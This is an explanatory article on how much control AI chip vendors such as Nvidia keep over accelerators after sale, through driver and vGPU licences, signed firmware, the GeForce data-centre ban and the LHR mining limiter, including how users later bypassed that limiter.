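# What AI chip vendors can do about chips they have already sold

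## What a vendor still controls after the sale

Nvidia, AMD and a handful of other companies design accelerators, chips built for the parallel arithmetic of AI. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed for video games. Vendors sell most accelerators outright, so the buyer owns them. But a GPU is useless without software, and the vendor keeps writing that software for years after the sale. The vendor is also involved in repairs, runs online services for its chips and chooses who gets the next generation. Post-sale leverage is the influence these roles give a vendor over chips it no longer owns. This leverage interests governments that restrict where accelerators may go and worries buyers who depend on a foreign supplier.

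### From chip designer to tenant

Nvidia designs its chips and pays others to make them. According to Nvidia's *Annual Review* (2026), foundries such as TSMC and Samsung produce the silicon wafers, and contractors such as Hon Hai and Wistron handle assembly and testing. The finished GPU goes to what Nvidia calls a direct customer, which may be a server maker, a distributor or a large cloud company. A server maker builds the GPU into a machine and sells the machine to an indirect customer, such as a neocloud (a company whose main business is renting out accelerators).

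The buyer named on Nvidia's invoice is therefore often not the company that runs the chip. Two direct customers accounted for 22% and 14% of Nvidia's $216 billion revenue in the year to January 2026. Nvidia estimates that 76% of its data-centre revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan came from end customers in the United States and Europe.

CoreWeave, an American neocloud, buys equipment by individual purchase order, with no long-term agreement that guarantees future supply, and rents the machines out. Its *2025 Annual Report* states that all its GPUs are Nvidia's because its customers' contracts require them. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI covers "bare metal" infrastructure, which means whole computers without the provider's virtualisation software between the tenant and the hardware. Nvidia is not a party to the agreement and appears only by implication, in a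 definition of hardware failure that includes manufacturer and firmware bugs beyond CoreWeave's reasonable control.

Nvidia has a contract with the server maker, the server maker with the operator (the company that runs the machines), and the operator with its tenant, which may have end users of its own. Nvidia often deals directly with large operators too, but it usually has no contract with the tenant whose work runs on the chip.

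The exception is software, which the vendor licenses to its users. Nvidia's licence for cloud tenants (2018) covers cases where the driver (the software through which programs use the chip) comes inside a virtual machine image from the cloud provider. A tenant who starts such a machine accepts a contract with Nvidia, quite possibly without noticing. The licence ends automatically if breached, and in any case within 90 days of the software leaving general availability. A tenant who installs a driver on a bare-metal machine accepts Nvidia's ordinary driver licence. Neither licence lets Nvidia log in to the machine or gives it any power over the tenant's account.

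### The layers of the stack

A GPU in a data centre sits under several layers of software, and the vendor's control differs at each layer. The last column below assumes that the operator has disconnected the machine from the internet and never installs anything new.

| Layer | Who owns it | Who can change it | On an isolated machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon | The buyer | Nobody, after manufacture | Works until it breaks |
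| Signed firmware | The vendor | The vendor writes it; the operator installs it | Keeps working |
| Kernel driver | The vendor, with some parts open source | The vendor; also the operator, for parts released as source code | Keeps working with the same operating system |
| Computing libraries (CUDA, ROCm) | Nvidia owns CUDA; AMD and outside contributors own ROCm | Nvidia for CUDA; anyone for the open parts of ROCm | Keep working for the programs they already support |
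| Optional licensed software | The vendor | The vendor | The chip computes, though a paid feature can lapse with its licence |
| Online services | The vendor | The vendor, at any time | Out of reach; the chip computes without them |

Firmware is the low-level software that runs on the chip or its board and handles jobs such as start-up and power management. To sign firmware, the vendor uses a secret key to compute a signature for each file. The chip checks that signature, typically with a matching public key that the manufacturer fixes in the hardware. At start-up, a small permanent program on the chip runs the check and loads the file only if the signature matches. Changing even one bit of the file makes the check fail.

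An owner therefore can't replace the vendor's firmware with its own. It can only install the vendor's new version or stay on the old one. Staying on the old one has no immediate drawback, because the ordinary signature check uses a key and a signed file that are already on the machine and needs no internet connection. The chip would still start even if the vendor went bankrupt. Signing new firmware also doesn't install it. Someone with administrator access, normally the operator, has to do that. The vendor has the most leverage when the operator wants an update for its own reasons, such as a security fix, and has to accept whatever else the vendor put in the file.

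The driver runs on the host computer, not on the chip. Nvidia has published source code for the part of its Linux driver that runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Other parts ship only as binaries (machine code without the source). Nvidia's driver licence of February 2025 allows users to modify what they receive as source but prohibits them from modifying or decompiling the binaries. An old driver keeps working in an unchanged system, but the operator may need a newer one after changing the system, for example by moving to a new operating system or adding a newer GPU that the old driver does not support.

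AI programs do their arithmetic through libraries that sit above the driver. Nvidia's platform for this is CUDA, and AMD's largely open-source counterpart is ROCm. Both run from copies on the operator's own disks, so an isolated owner can keep using them but misses later improvements. Nvidia tells its shareholders that software updates improve performance and lower running costs across its installed base over the life of a system. The claim is promotional, but it fairly describes what Nvidia could withhold.

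Nvidia charges extra for some software, including AI Enterprise, a suite of AI tools, and virtual GPU (vGPU), which divides one physical GPU among several virtual machines. A company training a model on bare metal needs neither. Nvidia also provides online services, including downloads, monitoring and attestation (a cryptographic proof of which chip is present and what firmware it runs). These are useful, but customers can mostly do without them. Nvidia says it is working with partners such as Palantir and Dell to expand its business into "air-gapped" sites, whose networks have no outside connection. This would hardly be possible if its chips had to contact an outside server in order to compute.

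### Why vendors sell the hardware and license the software

Patent law gives a chip designer very little control after a sale, at least in the United States. In the leading case, the printer maker Lexmark sold toner cartridges at full price, or at about 20% off to customers who signed a contract to use the cartridge once and return it only to Lexmark. A microchip on the discounted cartridges blocked reuse. Other firms collected the empties, defeated the microchip, refilled the cartridges and resold them. In 2010 Lexmark sued some of these firms for patent infringement.

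Lexmark lost its patent case over resold printer cartridges. In *Impression Products v. Lexmark International*, Chief Justice Roberts (2017) wrote for the US Supreme Court that a sale exhausts the seller's patent rights in the item, even where the seller attached clear restrictions. The Court applied the rule to sales abroad as well, with Justice Ginsburg dissenting on that point. The same rule applies to GPUs, so once Nvidia has sold a chip, it can't bring a US patent claim against the owner, or a later second-hand buyer, for running work that Nvidia dislikes.

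Contractual restrictions can survive the sale. Roberts accepted that Lexmark's may have been enforceable against the customers who signed them, but the refilling firms had signed nothing. The same problem arises when a GPU passes through a server maker, an operator and a reseller, because a promise made at the first sale doesn't bind a later owner unless that owner agrees to it too.

A vendor can use a software licence to bind later owners of a chip. Nvidia's driver licence applies to anyone who uses the driver, and anyone who rejects the terms must not use it. Even a chip's fourth owner, who has never dealt with Nvidia, makes a new agreement with it by installing the driver. Lexmark had no similar way to bind later owners of its printer cartridges, because nobody needs to download anything from Lexmark to refill one.

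Copyright law supports the arrangement. Under copyright's own exhaustion rule, the "first sale" doctrine, someone who buys a lawful copy of a work may resell that copy without permission. The rule applies only if the copy was sold. Nvidia's licence states that the software stays the property of Nvidia or its licensors, and grants only a revocable, non-transferable permission to use it. Roberts made a similar distinction for patents, reasoning that a licence passes on rights and that the patent holder is free to give up only some of them. Rantanen noted on the patent-law blog Patently-O that the ruling concerned sales and left open what patent holders can do through a licence. A vendor that sold its driver the way it sells its chips would lose much of this legal protection.

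Nvidia's driver licence is severe on paper. Users may run the firmware only on Nvidia hardware, may not bypass technical limits in the software, may not use the drivers for GeForce gaming cards in a data centre, and must obey export law. The licence ends automatically and without notice if a user breaches any term or joins a lawsuit against Nvidia over the software. The user must then stop using the driver and destroy every copy. Nvidia has no duty to support or update the software without a separate agreement, and it caps its total liability at five US dollars.

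But these are only legal duties, and the licence provides no way to disable the driver. An operator that has lost the right to use the driver still has a working copy. Nvidia would have to learn of the breach and then pursue it, in most disputes through arbitration in California. It may also ask courts anywhere for an order to protect its intellectual property, but such an order helps only if the operator has to obey that court.

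### Withholding and reaching in

Refusing to give an owner the next driver is different from stopping the machine they already have. People confuse the two when they talk about a vendor "controlling" its chips, but the distinction is central to this subject.

Withholding means refusing the owner something it will want later, such as an update, a spare part or a place in the queue for new chips. The vendor can do this without access to the machine, but it has no effect until the owner needs what is withheld. For a growing business, that can be soon. CoreWeave warns investors that trouble with suppliers could delay both new capacity and the replacement of defective equipment, and that its suppliers have no further obligations to it once they have filled an order. If they cut it off, though, the GPUs it has already installed would keep running. An isolated laboratory that runs a fixed set of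 programs might not notice a cut-off for years.

To change what a running machine does, a vendor needs a way to send it commands, such as a network connection, and code on the machine that will act on them. An operator can prevent this kind of control by blocking the commands.

A vendor with no path to a sold chip can still restrict it by building the condition in before the sale. Lexmark's microchip blocked the cartridge this way, so Lexmark did not have to send a signal when the toner ran out. The equivalent in an accelerator would be firmware that runs only while it holds an unexpired permit. The vendor could then stop the chip by withholding the next permit. Signed firmware would make this condition much harder to remove than Lexmark's microchip proved to be, because the owner could not install firmware that lacked the condition.

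A cloud provider holds the machines and runs the accounts, so it can cut off a customer's access to chips, a power that chip vendors mostly lack. CoreWeave's *Terms of Service* (2022) allow it to disable services or delete an account at any time for non-payment, and to suspend a customer's reserved machines immediately over a material violation. A large enough tenant can negotiate away most of that power. CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI forbids suspension except on listed grounds, which include a law-enforcement order, a binding demand from a regulator and an outage both sides have agreed to. CoreWeave must also help OpenAI contest a law-enforcement order if OpenAI wants to. Suspension cuts off the tenant but doesn't disable the chip, so another tenant can still use it. Nvidia could suspend a tenant on CoreWeave's machines only by persuading CoreWeave to do it, although Nvidia does have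 suspension clauses for the online services it runs itself.

### Five questions for any lever

A vendor can keep some control over a chip after selling it through means as different as a licence clause and a remote off-switch. Five questions help to judge how strong a given form of control is.

1. Whom does it bind? A supply agreement binds the company that signed it. A driver licence follows the software to whoever uses it. A condition in firmware affects everyone whose work is on the chip, including tenants who have never heard of it.

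2. What triggers it? It could be a breach of contract, a missed payment, a government order, the expiry of a date, or simply a decision by the vendor. Some triggers also depend on the vendor finding something out. A breach that Nvidia never hears of ends the driver licence in law and changes nothing in the data centre.

3. How fast does it act? A cloud provider can suspend an account at once. Arbitration is slow, and a refusal to supply new chips may take a whole hardware generation to be felt.

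4. Does the chip stop computing? Most levers leave it running, perhaps without a feature, perhaps on ageing software. A few would halt it, and a cloud suspension halts one tenant's work while the chip stays available to others.

5. Can the operator avoid it? Sometimes blocking a network connection or declining an update is enough. An operator can also ignore a licence and accept the legal risk, which is small in a country whose courts won't enforce it. Signed firmware is much harder to get around, but only if the restriction is already in the version on the chip.

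## The ban on GeForce drivers in data centres

In late 2017 Nvidia changed the driver licence for its GeForce gaming cards and its pricier Titan cards to exclude data centres. Under the GeForce licence from that period, the software "is not licensed for datacenter deployment", except for blockchain processing, the computing that secures cryptocurrencies such as Ether. The clause does not restrict the cards themselves, which the licence describes as sold. But a GeForce card does little useful computing without Nvidia's driver, so an owner who obeyed the new terms could no longer use one for AI in a data centre.

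The change seems to date from 30 November 2017. Sakura Internet, a Japanese hosting company, gave that date in a notice to customers three weeks later, which the hardware news site TechPowerUp reproduced in machine translation. The technology news site The Register, in *Nvidia* (2018), described a cached copy of the licence, dated 31 December, that still lacked the clause. Sakura's notice is better evidence because it cited the clause by number ten days earlier. The sources may conflict because Nvidia updated its web pages at different times.

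### A $699 card and a $9,000 card

The GTX 1080 Ti, a high-end gaming card of the time, cost $699. Nvidia's Tesla V100, then its latest data-centre card, cost over $9,000, and the DGX-1, an Nvidia server built around V100s, cost about $150,000. The V100 was a much better chip. The Register reported that it could do about 7 trillion double-precision calculations a second, compared with 0.355 trillion for the 1080 Ti. Double precision, which uses 64 bits for each number, matters for many scientific simulations, but neural networks don't need it. For some AI work, a buyer could therefore do better with several gaming cards.

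Nvidia said it had never designed GeForce and Titan cards for data centres, where cards run around the clock in stacked racks. Its Tesla cards came with a three-year warranty for data-centre work, business support and guaranteed continuity of supply. Those differences are real, but they are a better reason to refuse warranty claims than to forbid using GeForce and Titan cards in data centres.

The blockchain exception is also hard to reconcile with Nvidia's explanation, since cryptocurrency miners run their cards day and night too. Morris (2018) suggested in *Fortune* that the exception had a commercial reason. Many people thought cryptocurrency was in a bubble, so Nvidia had not courted miners aggressively and was happy to take their short-term business, but it had a longer-term interest in moving AI customers to its expensive chips. The trade publication DatacenterDynamics reported in *Nvidia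 updates GeForce EULA to prohibit data center use* that many people saw the clause as a way to make customers pay for Tesla cards. A commercial explanation fits the exception better than the engineering one.

Some customers were angry. A technician at an academic medical research facility told The Register that much of researchers' data doesn't need a Tesla card's precision, and that exposing researchers to legal threats was "frankly disgusting". In *Nvidia's change of licensing terms*, a thread on a forum for the translation software OpenNMT, one user asked whether the change would hurt small companies and schools. Another replied that most of them were too small to count as a data centre. Nvidia told reporters that it did not intend to prohibit non-commercial or research uses below "data center scale".

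### The current licence, clause by clause

Nvidia has since dropped the blockchain exception. It is missing from the driver licence of February 2023 and from the current version of February 2025, although Nvidia's Singapore website still carried the older text in July 2026. Three clauses of the current licence matter most to a company that wants to put GeForce cards in a data centre and rent them out.

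Clause 2.6 forbids users from bypassing the software's encryption, security, authentication or any other "technical limitation". The clause makes no exception for limits that Nvidia adds for purely commercial reasons, such as the cap on cryptocurrency mining that it later built into some gaming cards. An owner who patches a driver to remove such a limit breaches the licence, even if the hardware was always capable of the work.

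Clause 2.7 forbids users from renting out the software or using it to provide "commercial hosting services", except where the licence expressly allows this. The clause is not limited to gaming cards. Read literally, it requires any cloud company that installs the driver on machines it rents out to get separate permission from Nvidia.

Clause 2.8 licenses GeForce and Titan software only for GeForce or Titan hardware "you own", and not for data-centre deployment. The ownership requirement closes a gap in clause 2.7. Without it, a hosting company could rent out bare machines and leave each tenant to install the driver. Tenants don't own the GeForce cards in rented machines, so they have no licence to run the driver there. For Nvidia's other hardware, the licence lets people use the driver on infrastructure they own or lease.

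The licence never defines "datacenter". When The Register asked for a definition in 2018, Nvidia's spokesperson replied that there were many types of data centre, which were typically larger than an office or university network and often had racks of servers that gave many users access to always-on GPUs. Lambda, an American company that sells and rents GPU machines, gave its own interpretation in *NVIDIA GeForce Datacenter Ban*, a post on its forum. It said that a small rack in an office server room, which staff use as remote workstations, couldn't reasonably count, while a warehouse full of servers almost certainly would. Many cases fall between these two, such as a university cluster with 200 cards or a start-up's cage in a shared building, both of which fit most of Nvidia's description.

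The term "GeForce software" is also vague. Nvidia's Linux driver packages commonly support both gaming and data-centre cards, so whether a file counts as GeForce software may depend on the card in the machine.

Nvidia's assurance to researchers isn't in the licence either. Clause 18 makes the written text the whole agreement, overriding earlier statements, and allows changes only in a document signed by both sides. A university that relies on what a spokesperson told reporters in 2018 therefore depends mostly on Nvidia's goodwill. The fact that Nvidia has tolerated a practice for years also gives the university little protection, because under clause 19 a delay in enforcing a term does not waive it.

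Nvidia has weak means of discovering a breach. Clause 8 obliges users to cooperate and provide "reasonably requested information" to verify their compliance. It doesn't let Nvidia enter a building or inspect a machine, and a user who refuses to cooperate faces only the general consequences of a breach. Clause 13 says that Nvidia collects configuration data, such as the type of GPU, when someone installs the driver on Windows. It doesn't mention Linux, which most AI servers run.

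Under clause 5, Nvidia may provide updates "at its option", and an update falls under the same licence unless it comes with its own terms. So Nvidia can add a restriction to the next driver, and users who want that driver have to accept it.

### What a breach would let Nvidia do

Since a breach ends the licence but leaves the driver working, Nvidia would have to do something more to have any practical effect.

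Nvidia could sue the operator for breach of contract. To win substantial damages, it would probably have to prove a loss, for example by showing that the operator would otherwise have bought data-centre cards. The licence also makes the user cover Nvidia's losses and legal costs from claims that arise out of unlicensed use, such as a tenant's claim that Nvidia was to blame for a failure in a GeForce server.

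A copyright claim would be more dangerous to the operator. US law allows a court to award up to $150,000 for each work wilfully infringed, if the owner registered the copyright in time. A thousand installations of one driver would count as one work. An injunction, a court order to stop using the software, is the bigger threat because it could idle the whole fleet.

Nvidia could also refuse to sell the operator any more chips, without having to show a breach or go to court. Sellers of its chips have already used supply to control who rents them. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) relays a CNBC report that sellers had threatened to cut off neoclouds with Chinese tenants.

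Whether Nvidia has a copyright claim depends on whether the ban is a condition of the licence or a promise, which US courts call a covenant. A condition limits the permission to copy, so someone who ignores it is copying without permission and infringes copyright. Someone who breaks a promise still has permission to copy, so they have only breached a contract.

The leading American case on this distinction is *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010). MDY Industries sold Glider, a program that played the early levels of the video game *World of Warcraft* automatically. The game's publisher, Blizzard, banned such bots in its terms of use. It argued that players who ran Glider exceeded their licence, and so infringed its copyright each time their computers copied the game into working memory. The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, disagreed and held that the ban on bots was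 a covenant. A breach is copyright infringement only if the user exceeds the limits of the licence and the forbidden act involves one of the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying or altering the work. Playing with a bot met neither requirement. Every program copies itself into memory as it runs, so the court feared that a looser rule would let software companies turn any behaviour they disliked into copyright infringement.

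The court still held MDY liable under a separate law against trafficking in tools that defeat technical protections, because Glider got around Blizzard's anti-bot software. A company that sold a tool for removing a limit in Nvidia's driver might face a similar claim, as well as a claim for any breach of clause 2.6.

Nvidia's wording helps it on the first half of the test. The clause describes data-centre use as "not licensed", in a section headed "Limitations", rather than just having users promise to avoid it. The second half is harder, because a server's location has little to do with copyright. Installing a driver does make a copy, so an operator that installs it on a thousand data-centre servers makes a thousand copies that the licence arguably doesn't cover. But if someone installs the driver in an office and later moves the machine to a data centre, the only new copying is the routine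 kind that the Ninth Circuit refused to treat as decisive.

Nvidia could reply that the breach ended the licence, so all later copying was unauthorised. That argument would turn every promise in the agreement into a condition, which is close to the result the court was trying to prevent. Blizzard's terms and Nvidia's licence also both chose Delaware law, and Delaware courts prefer to read an unclear term as a promise. The copyright claim is therefore plausible but untested, while the contract claim looks straightforward where a site is plainly a data centre.

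European law treats licence breaches differently. In *IT Development v. Free Mobile* (2019), a French software company accused a telecoms operator of modifying its program in breach of a licence. The EU's Court of Justice held that breaking a licence term about the owner's copyright counts as infringement under the EU directive on enforcing intellectual property. This could help Nvidia if a court accepted that its ban on data-centre use is such a term.

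Other European rules give the owner some limited help. In *UsedSoft v. Oracle* (2012), the same court treated a permanent software licence granted for a fee as a sale, so Oracle could not stop customers from reselling theirs. Nvidia gives its drivers away, but a buyer could argue that the price of the card includes the driver. Even if that argument succeeded, it would protect the right to resell the driver, not a right to use it in a data centre. National contract law may matter more. German courts, for instance, can strike out surprising or unreasonably one-sided standard terms, even between businesses. No European court is known to have ruled on the GeForce clause.

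### Sakura Internet and the missing lawsuits

Sakura is the best-documented target of the clause. It rented out servers with four GPUs each, some with Titan X cards. In a notice dated 21 December 2017, Sakura reported that Nvidia had written to say that downloading the GeForce driver to these servers infringed Nvidia's copyright. Nvidia was therefore treating the clause as a condition of the licence, not just a promise. The machine translation of the notice is unclear about exactly what Nvidia demanded, but it ties the demand to drivers downloaded on or after 7 December.

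Sakura said it was discussing the letter with experts. Meanwhile, to avoid inconveniencing customers, it temporarily stopped offering new Titan X servers but kept offering servers with Tesla cards. The notice doesn't mention switching off the Titan X machines Sakura had already rented out. The letter made a large hosting company stop selling a product within weeks of the licence change, without a court ruling or any change to the chips.

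There is no public record of Nvidia suing anyone over the clause. Some disputes may have ended in private, particularly because the 2025 licence sends most of them to arbitration, which isn't normally public. In 2018 Nvidia said that when it learned of an unlicensed use, it would work with the user to understand the reasons and find an alternative. It told anyone planning such a use to contact its enterprise sales department. A company that breaks the clause is also a potential customer for Nvidia's more expensive cards.

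Nvidia may also have discouraged the use of GeForce cards in servers by limiting which designs reached the market. In 2021 several manufacturers sold RTX 3090 cards with a "blower", a single fan that pushes hot air out of the back of the machine. This design suits servers, where cards sit close together. Tom's Hardware reported in *RTX 3090/3080 Blower Cards Are Coming Back, in a Limited Fashion* that Nvidia had ended the blower versions of that generation because its partners were putting them into servers and workstations.

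The evidence for this is weaker than the report suggests. When the manufacturer Gigabyte abruptly cancelled its blower model, another Tom's Hardware article, *Gigabyte Rains On Partners' Parade By Cancelling GeForce RTX 3090 Turbo*, called pressure from Nvidia only "plausible". Another manufacturer, Galax, later brought blower cards back, though not in the United States. CRN's *Gigabyte Axes GeForce RTX 3090 TURBO, Disrupting Partner Server Plans* quoted the analyst Karl Freund, who saw the episode as an example of the risk of building servers around desktop products. Cancelling a model did not affect the cards that people already owned.

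### GeForce cards in data centres in 2026

Hosting companies have rented out GeForce cards openly for years. In *GeForce Software Licence*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, the founder of a cloud start-up asked how this could be legal, and pointed to LeaderGPU, which advertised GeForce RTX servers and described itself as a member of Inception, Nvidia's programme for start-ups. Someone replied, as if on Nvidia's behalf, that "we" don't allow GeForce in data centres, except for blockchain, and that customers who use it there violate the licence. The person did not say what Nvidia would do about those customers. In 2025 the American cloud company RunPod was still offering GeForce RTX 4090 cards by the hour, including cards in commercial data centres.

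Demand has grown since. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's RTX 5090 cards are ending up in AI servers in bulk* (2026) reported in September that the cheapest American listings for the RTX 5090, the top GeForce card, had passed $5,000, up from a launch price of $1,999 the year before. Some of the servers using these cards may be in offices or laboratories, where the clause arguably doesn't apply. But open rental was common in 2025, bulk buying for servers continued in 2026, and there is no sign that Nvidia has stopped either.

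The clause may still influence larger and more cautious companies. The German hosting company Hetzner once rented out servers with GeForce GTX 1080 cards. When it returned to GPU servers, it chose a professional card, the RTX 4000 SFF Ada, at €184 a month. LowEndBox reported a customer's complaint on a hosting forum that the new card could draw only 70 watts, compared with 180 for the old one. *Hetzner launches GEX45 GPU server for AI workloads* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Hetzner's latest model also has a professional card. Hetzner may have chosen these cards to avoid a legal risk, but lower power use or the newest card's error-correcting memory would also explain the choice, and the company has not publicly blamed the licence.

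### Old drivers and open source code

An operator might try to avoid the clause by using a driver from before the change. After talking to its lawyers, Lambda thought that any driver released before 30 November 2017 should still be fine to use. This is a sensible reading, since the old licence could be modified only by a signed document. In its letter to Sakura, Nvidia seems to have used the date of download instead, so the clause would also apply to someone who downloaded an old driver after the change. The disagreement hardly matters now, because a 2017 driver cannot run an RTX 5090, which came out in 2025, and new AI software often needs a newer driver even on old cards.

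More recent drivers do not avoid the ban, but their terms differ. Driver 560.35.03, for example, carries the licence of February 2023. Clauses 2.6 to 2.8 are the same as in the 2025 version, but disputes go to the courts of Santa Clara County instead of arbitration. An operator running several driver versions may therefore have several slightly different contracts with Nvidia.

The ban does not cover the whole driver. In May 2022, Nvidia released the kernel modules of its Linux driver under two open source licences, MIT and GPL. Neither restricts where people may use the code, so an operator may run, change and share the modules in a data centre.

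Owners have used this freedom to remove a restriction on the RTX 4090. Nvidia's standard driver doesn't let these cards exchange data directly with each other, which slows down work spread over several cards. In 2024 the American start-up tiny corp published a modified version of the open modules that enabled these direct transfers. Clause 2.6 would forbid the same change to Nvidia's closed driver, but the MIT licence lets anyone make it to the open modules.

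But the modules can't run an AI program on their own. They load Nvidia's proprietary firmware, which does much of the work of managing the chip, and they pass on instructions from the CUDA libraries, which are also proprietary. An operator that downloads the modules separately still needs CUDA's user-level driver, which Nvidia supplies under the licence with the data-centre clause. Developers, chiefly engineers at the software companies Collabora and Red Hat, have written NVK, a fully open alternative to this layer that supports the graphics and computing standard Vulkan. Some AI programs can use Vulkan, but most use CUDA, so an operator that switched to NVK would give up much of the software that makes an Nvidia card worth buying. It would also still depend on Nvidia's signed firmware.

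The CUDA toolkit, which programmers use to write software for Nvidia's GPUs, has its own licence. It bars users from decompiling or reverse-engineering the toolkit's output to translate it for other companies' chips. The term attracted wide attention in 2024 because of projects such as ZLUDA, a translation layer that lets unmodified CUDA programs run on AMD's GPUs. The restriction mainly makes it harder for customers to switch to another company's chips. It does not stop developers from recompiling their own source code for AMD, and it has no effect on work that stays on Nvidia's chips.

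## Two limits enforced by software: the mining limiter and the virtual GPU licence

Unlike its ban on GeForce drivers in data centres, two of Nvidia's other restrictions are enforced by software that slows the chip down. In February 2021 Nvidia began limiting how fast its new gaming cards could mine the cryptocurrency Ether, but by May 2022 mining software had fully defeated the limit on most of them. The older restriction is the vGPU licence, which a virtual machine has to obtain from a server to keep using its share of a GPU at full speed. Nvidia has sold vGPU this way since the mid-2010s, and the licence still works.

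### A limit on mining Ether

Until September 2022, people could earn Ether by mining, in which computers competed to calculate hashes, the fixed-length outputs that a function produces from any input. A miner's expected income rose in proportion to the number of hashes calculated per second, and GPUs calculate them quickly. When cryptocurrency prices climbed in late 2020, miners bought gaming GPUs in bulk, often with automated shopping bots, and gamers struggled to find any.

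On 18 February 2021, Nvidia announced that drivers for the RTX 3060, a mid-priced gaming card due on sale a week later, would detect Ethereum mining and cut mining speed by around 50%. Games and AI programs would run normally. In the same blog post, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021), Nvidia introduced the Cryptocurrency Mining Processor (CMP), a line of cards for professional miners that had no display outputs. Nvidia made them from chips that fell short of the GeForce specification, so CMP sales would not reduce the supply of gaming cards.

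In 2017 Nvidia exempted blockchain work from its data-centre ban. Four years later miners were crowding out its other customers, and Nvidia wanted to steer them to a separate product, the CMP. The limiter therefore helped gamers and also protected CMP sales.

The announcement described a limit in the driver, which worried the hardware site AnandTech. Its article *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* pointed out that miners needed to hack only one driver. Every RTX 3060 could then use that driver to mine at full speed, even if Nvidia later released better ones.

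Bryan Del Rizzo, an Nvidia spokesman, replied on Twitter that the limiter was "not just a driver thing". According to TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060*, he described a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware that prevented anyone from removing the limiter. Nvidia didn't publish the details, but the method resembles the signature check on firmware. The driver recognises the mining program, and the chip and firmware check that the driver is genuine. A driver edited to remove the limit should fail that check.

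### From launch to removal

The limiter first failed within weeks, when Nvidia itself released a driver that lacked the complete limiter. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* reported the release of this test driver for developers, version 470.05, in March 2021. Notebookcheck put the card's speed at 25 million hashes a second with the limiter and between 45 and 50 million with the new driver. Nvidia admitted that the driver contained internal development code that removed the limiter "in some configurations". It withdrew the file, but miners already had copies.

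This is compatible with Nvidia's claim about a secure handshake, although Notebookcheck thought it was a contradiction. A handshake of this kind can confirm that a driver came from Nvidia, and signatures stop outsiders from changing the file, but a genuine Nvidia driver with the limit switched off by mistake would still pass the check.

Nvidia restored the limiter in driver 466.27 at the end of April, as Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again* reported. Cards shipped from mid-May would require the updated limiter. Nvidia had no way to delete the March driver from computers that already had it, so owners of the first RTX 3060s could keep using that driver.

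In May 2021 Nvidia extended the limit to new versions of the RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti, cards it had been selling without one. It labelled the new versions "Lite Hash Rate", or LHR, so buyers could tell them apart. Windows Central's *NVIDIA halves hash rate of RTX 3080, 3070, 3060 Ti* quoted Nvidia as saying that the limit applied only to newly manufactured cards "and not to cards already purchased". Nvidia had made the same statement in February, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia is 'not limiting the performance of GPUs already sold'*.

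In August 2021 the developers of NBMiner, a popular mining program, released a version that let LHR cards mine at about 70% of their unrestricted speed.

In February 2022 an extortion group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's network. The group said it had copied about a terabyte of data and threatened to publish it unless Nvidia removed the limiter from its RTX 30-series cards. It later demanded that Nvidia make its drivers open source too. Nvidia confirmed that the intruders had taken employee passwords and some proprietary information, but left the limiter in place. The leaked files included two expired certificates that Nvidia had once used to sign Windows software, and other criminals soon used them to make malware look legitimate. These were not the keys that GPUs use to check firmware, but the episode showed that a break-in at a vendor's network can compromise its signing system, and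 that a restriction on millions of cards gives thieves something to bargain over.

In May 2022 NiceHash, a marketplace for mining power, released software that restored full speed on most LHR cards, and NBMiner soon did the same. Some people suspected from the timing that the stolen data had helped, but nobody has shown this publicly.

On 15 September 2022 Ethereum switched to a system that doesn't use mining, a change known as the Merge. In October users found that Nvidia's driver 522.25 had removed the mining limit on LHR cards. By then miners no longer needed to get around the limit and had lost their main reason to mine.

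TechPowerUp judged that LHR had failed to ease the shortage, and that only the crash in cryptocurrency prices and the Merge reduced demand. That may be slightly harsh, because the limit on most LHR cards held completely for a few months and partly for about nine more, during a boom that lasted less than two years. Nobody knows how many extra cards miners would have bought without it. But LHR clearly failed as a lasting control on what owners did with their cards.

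### How a virtual machine gets its licence

vGPU has two parts. Nvidia's software in the hypervisor, the layer that runs the virtual machines, divides up the physical GPU, and an Nvidia driver inside each virtual machine uses its share. A hospital might give fifty radiologists a virtual desktop each, or a cloud provider might rent a quarter of a large GPU to a customer with a small model.

The driver inside the virtual machine enforces the licence. The process has four steps:

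1. The customer buys licences, which appear in its account on Nvidia's licensing website. An administrator there creates a licence server and assigns some of the licences to it.
2. The administrator downloads a small file, the client configuration token, and copies it to each virtual machine. The token tells the machine where to find the server. By default it is valid for 12 years, so it rarely causes trouble.
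3. When the virtual machine starts, it contacts the server over an encrypted connection and borrows a licence from the pool.
4. The machine renews the licence while it runs and returns it when it shuts down, which frees it for another machine.

A borrowed licence, or lease, lasts only a short time. Luk (2021), an IT consultant who blogs about virtual desktops, gave the default at the time as one day and the permitted range as 10 minutes to seven days. Nvidia's *Licensing*, part of its current documentation for AI customers, includes a sample status report from 17 June 2025 in which the licence expires the next day. Leases evidently last longer under other settings. Nvidia warns in *Licenses remain checked out when VMs are forcibly powered off* that if someone cuts a virtual machine's power without shutting it down first, its licence stays unavailable to others for seven days.

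Every lease depends on what the customer has paid for. Nvidia's terms for vGPU products grant the right to use the software "for the duration of the license", subject to payment. According to Nvidia's *Licensing Issues*, if a machine borrows a licence on the last day of a subscription, the lease may expire without renewing, even if the customer has already bought the next subscription. Nvidia advises customers to borrow at least a day earlier.

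### What happens without a licence

A virtual machine that fails to get a licence still starts, and its GPU runs at full capability for 20 minutes. After that, the effect depends on the type of vGPU. Nvidia sells one type for computing, including AI, and several for graphics. Nvidia's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide* for release 16 describes the effect on the graphics types, which can also run CUDA programs.

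| Time since the machine started | vGPU for computing | vGPU for graphics |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 minutes | Full capability | Full capability |
| 20 minutes to 24 hours | Computing speed falls to an idle level | At most 15 frames a second; CUDA programs slow down |
| After 24 hours | Still at an idle level | At most 3 frames a second; CUDA stops working; less of the GPU is available, so some programs fail |

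The 20-minute limit effectively stops AI work, because a training run at idle speed is useless even if the program hasn't crashed. The limit doesn't harm the chip, and the driver restores full capability as soon as the machine gets a licence.

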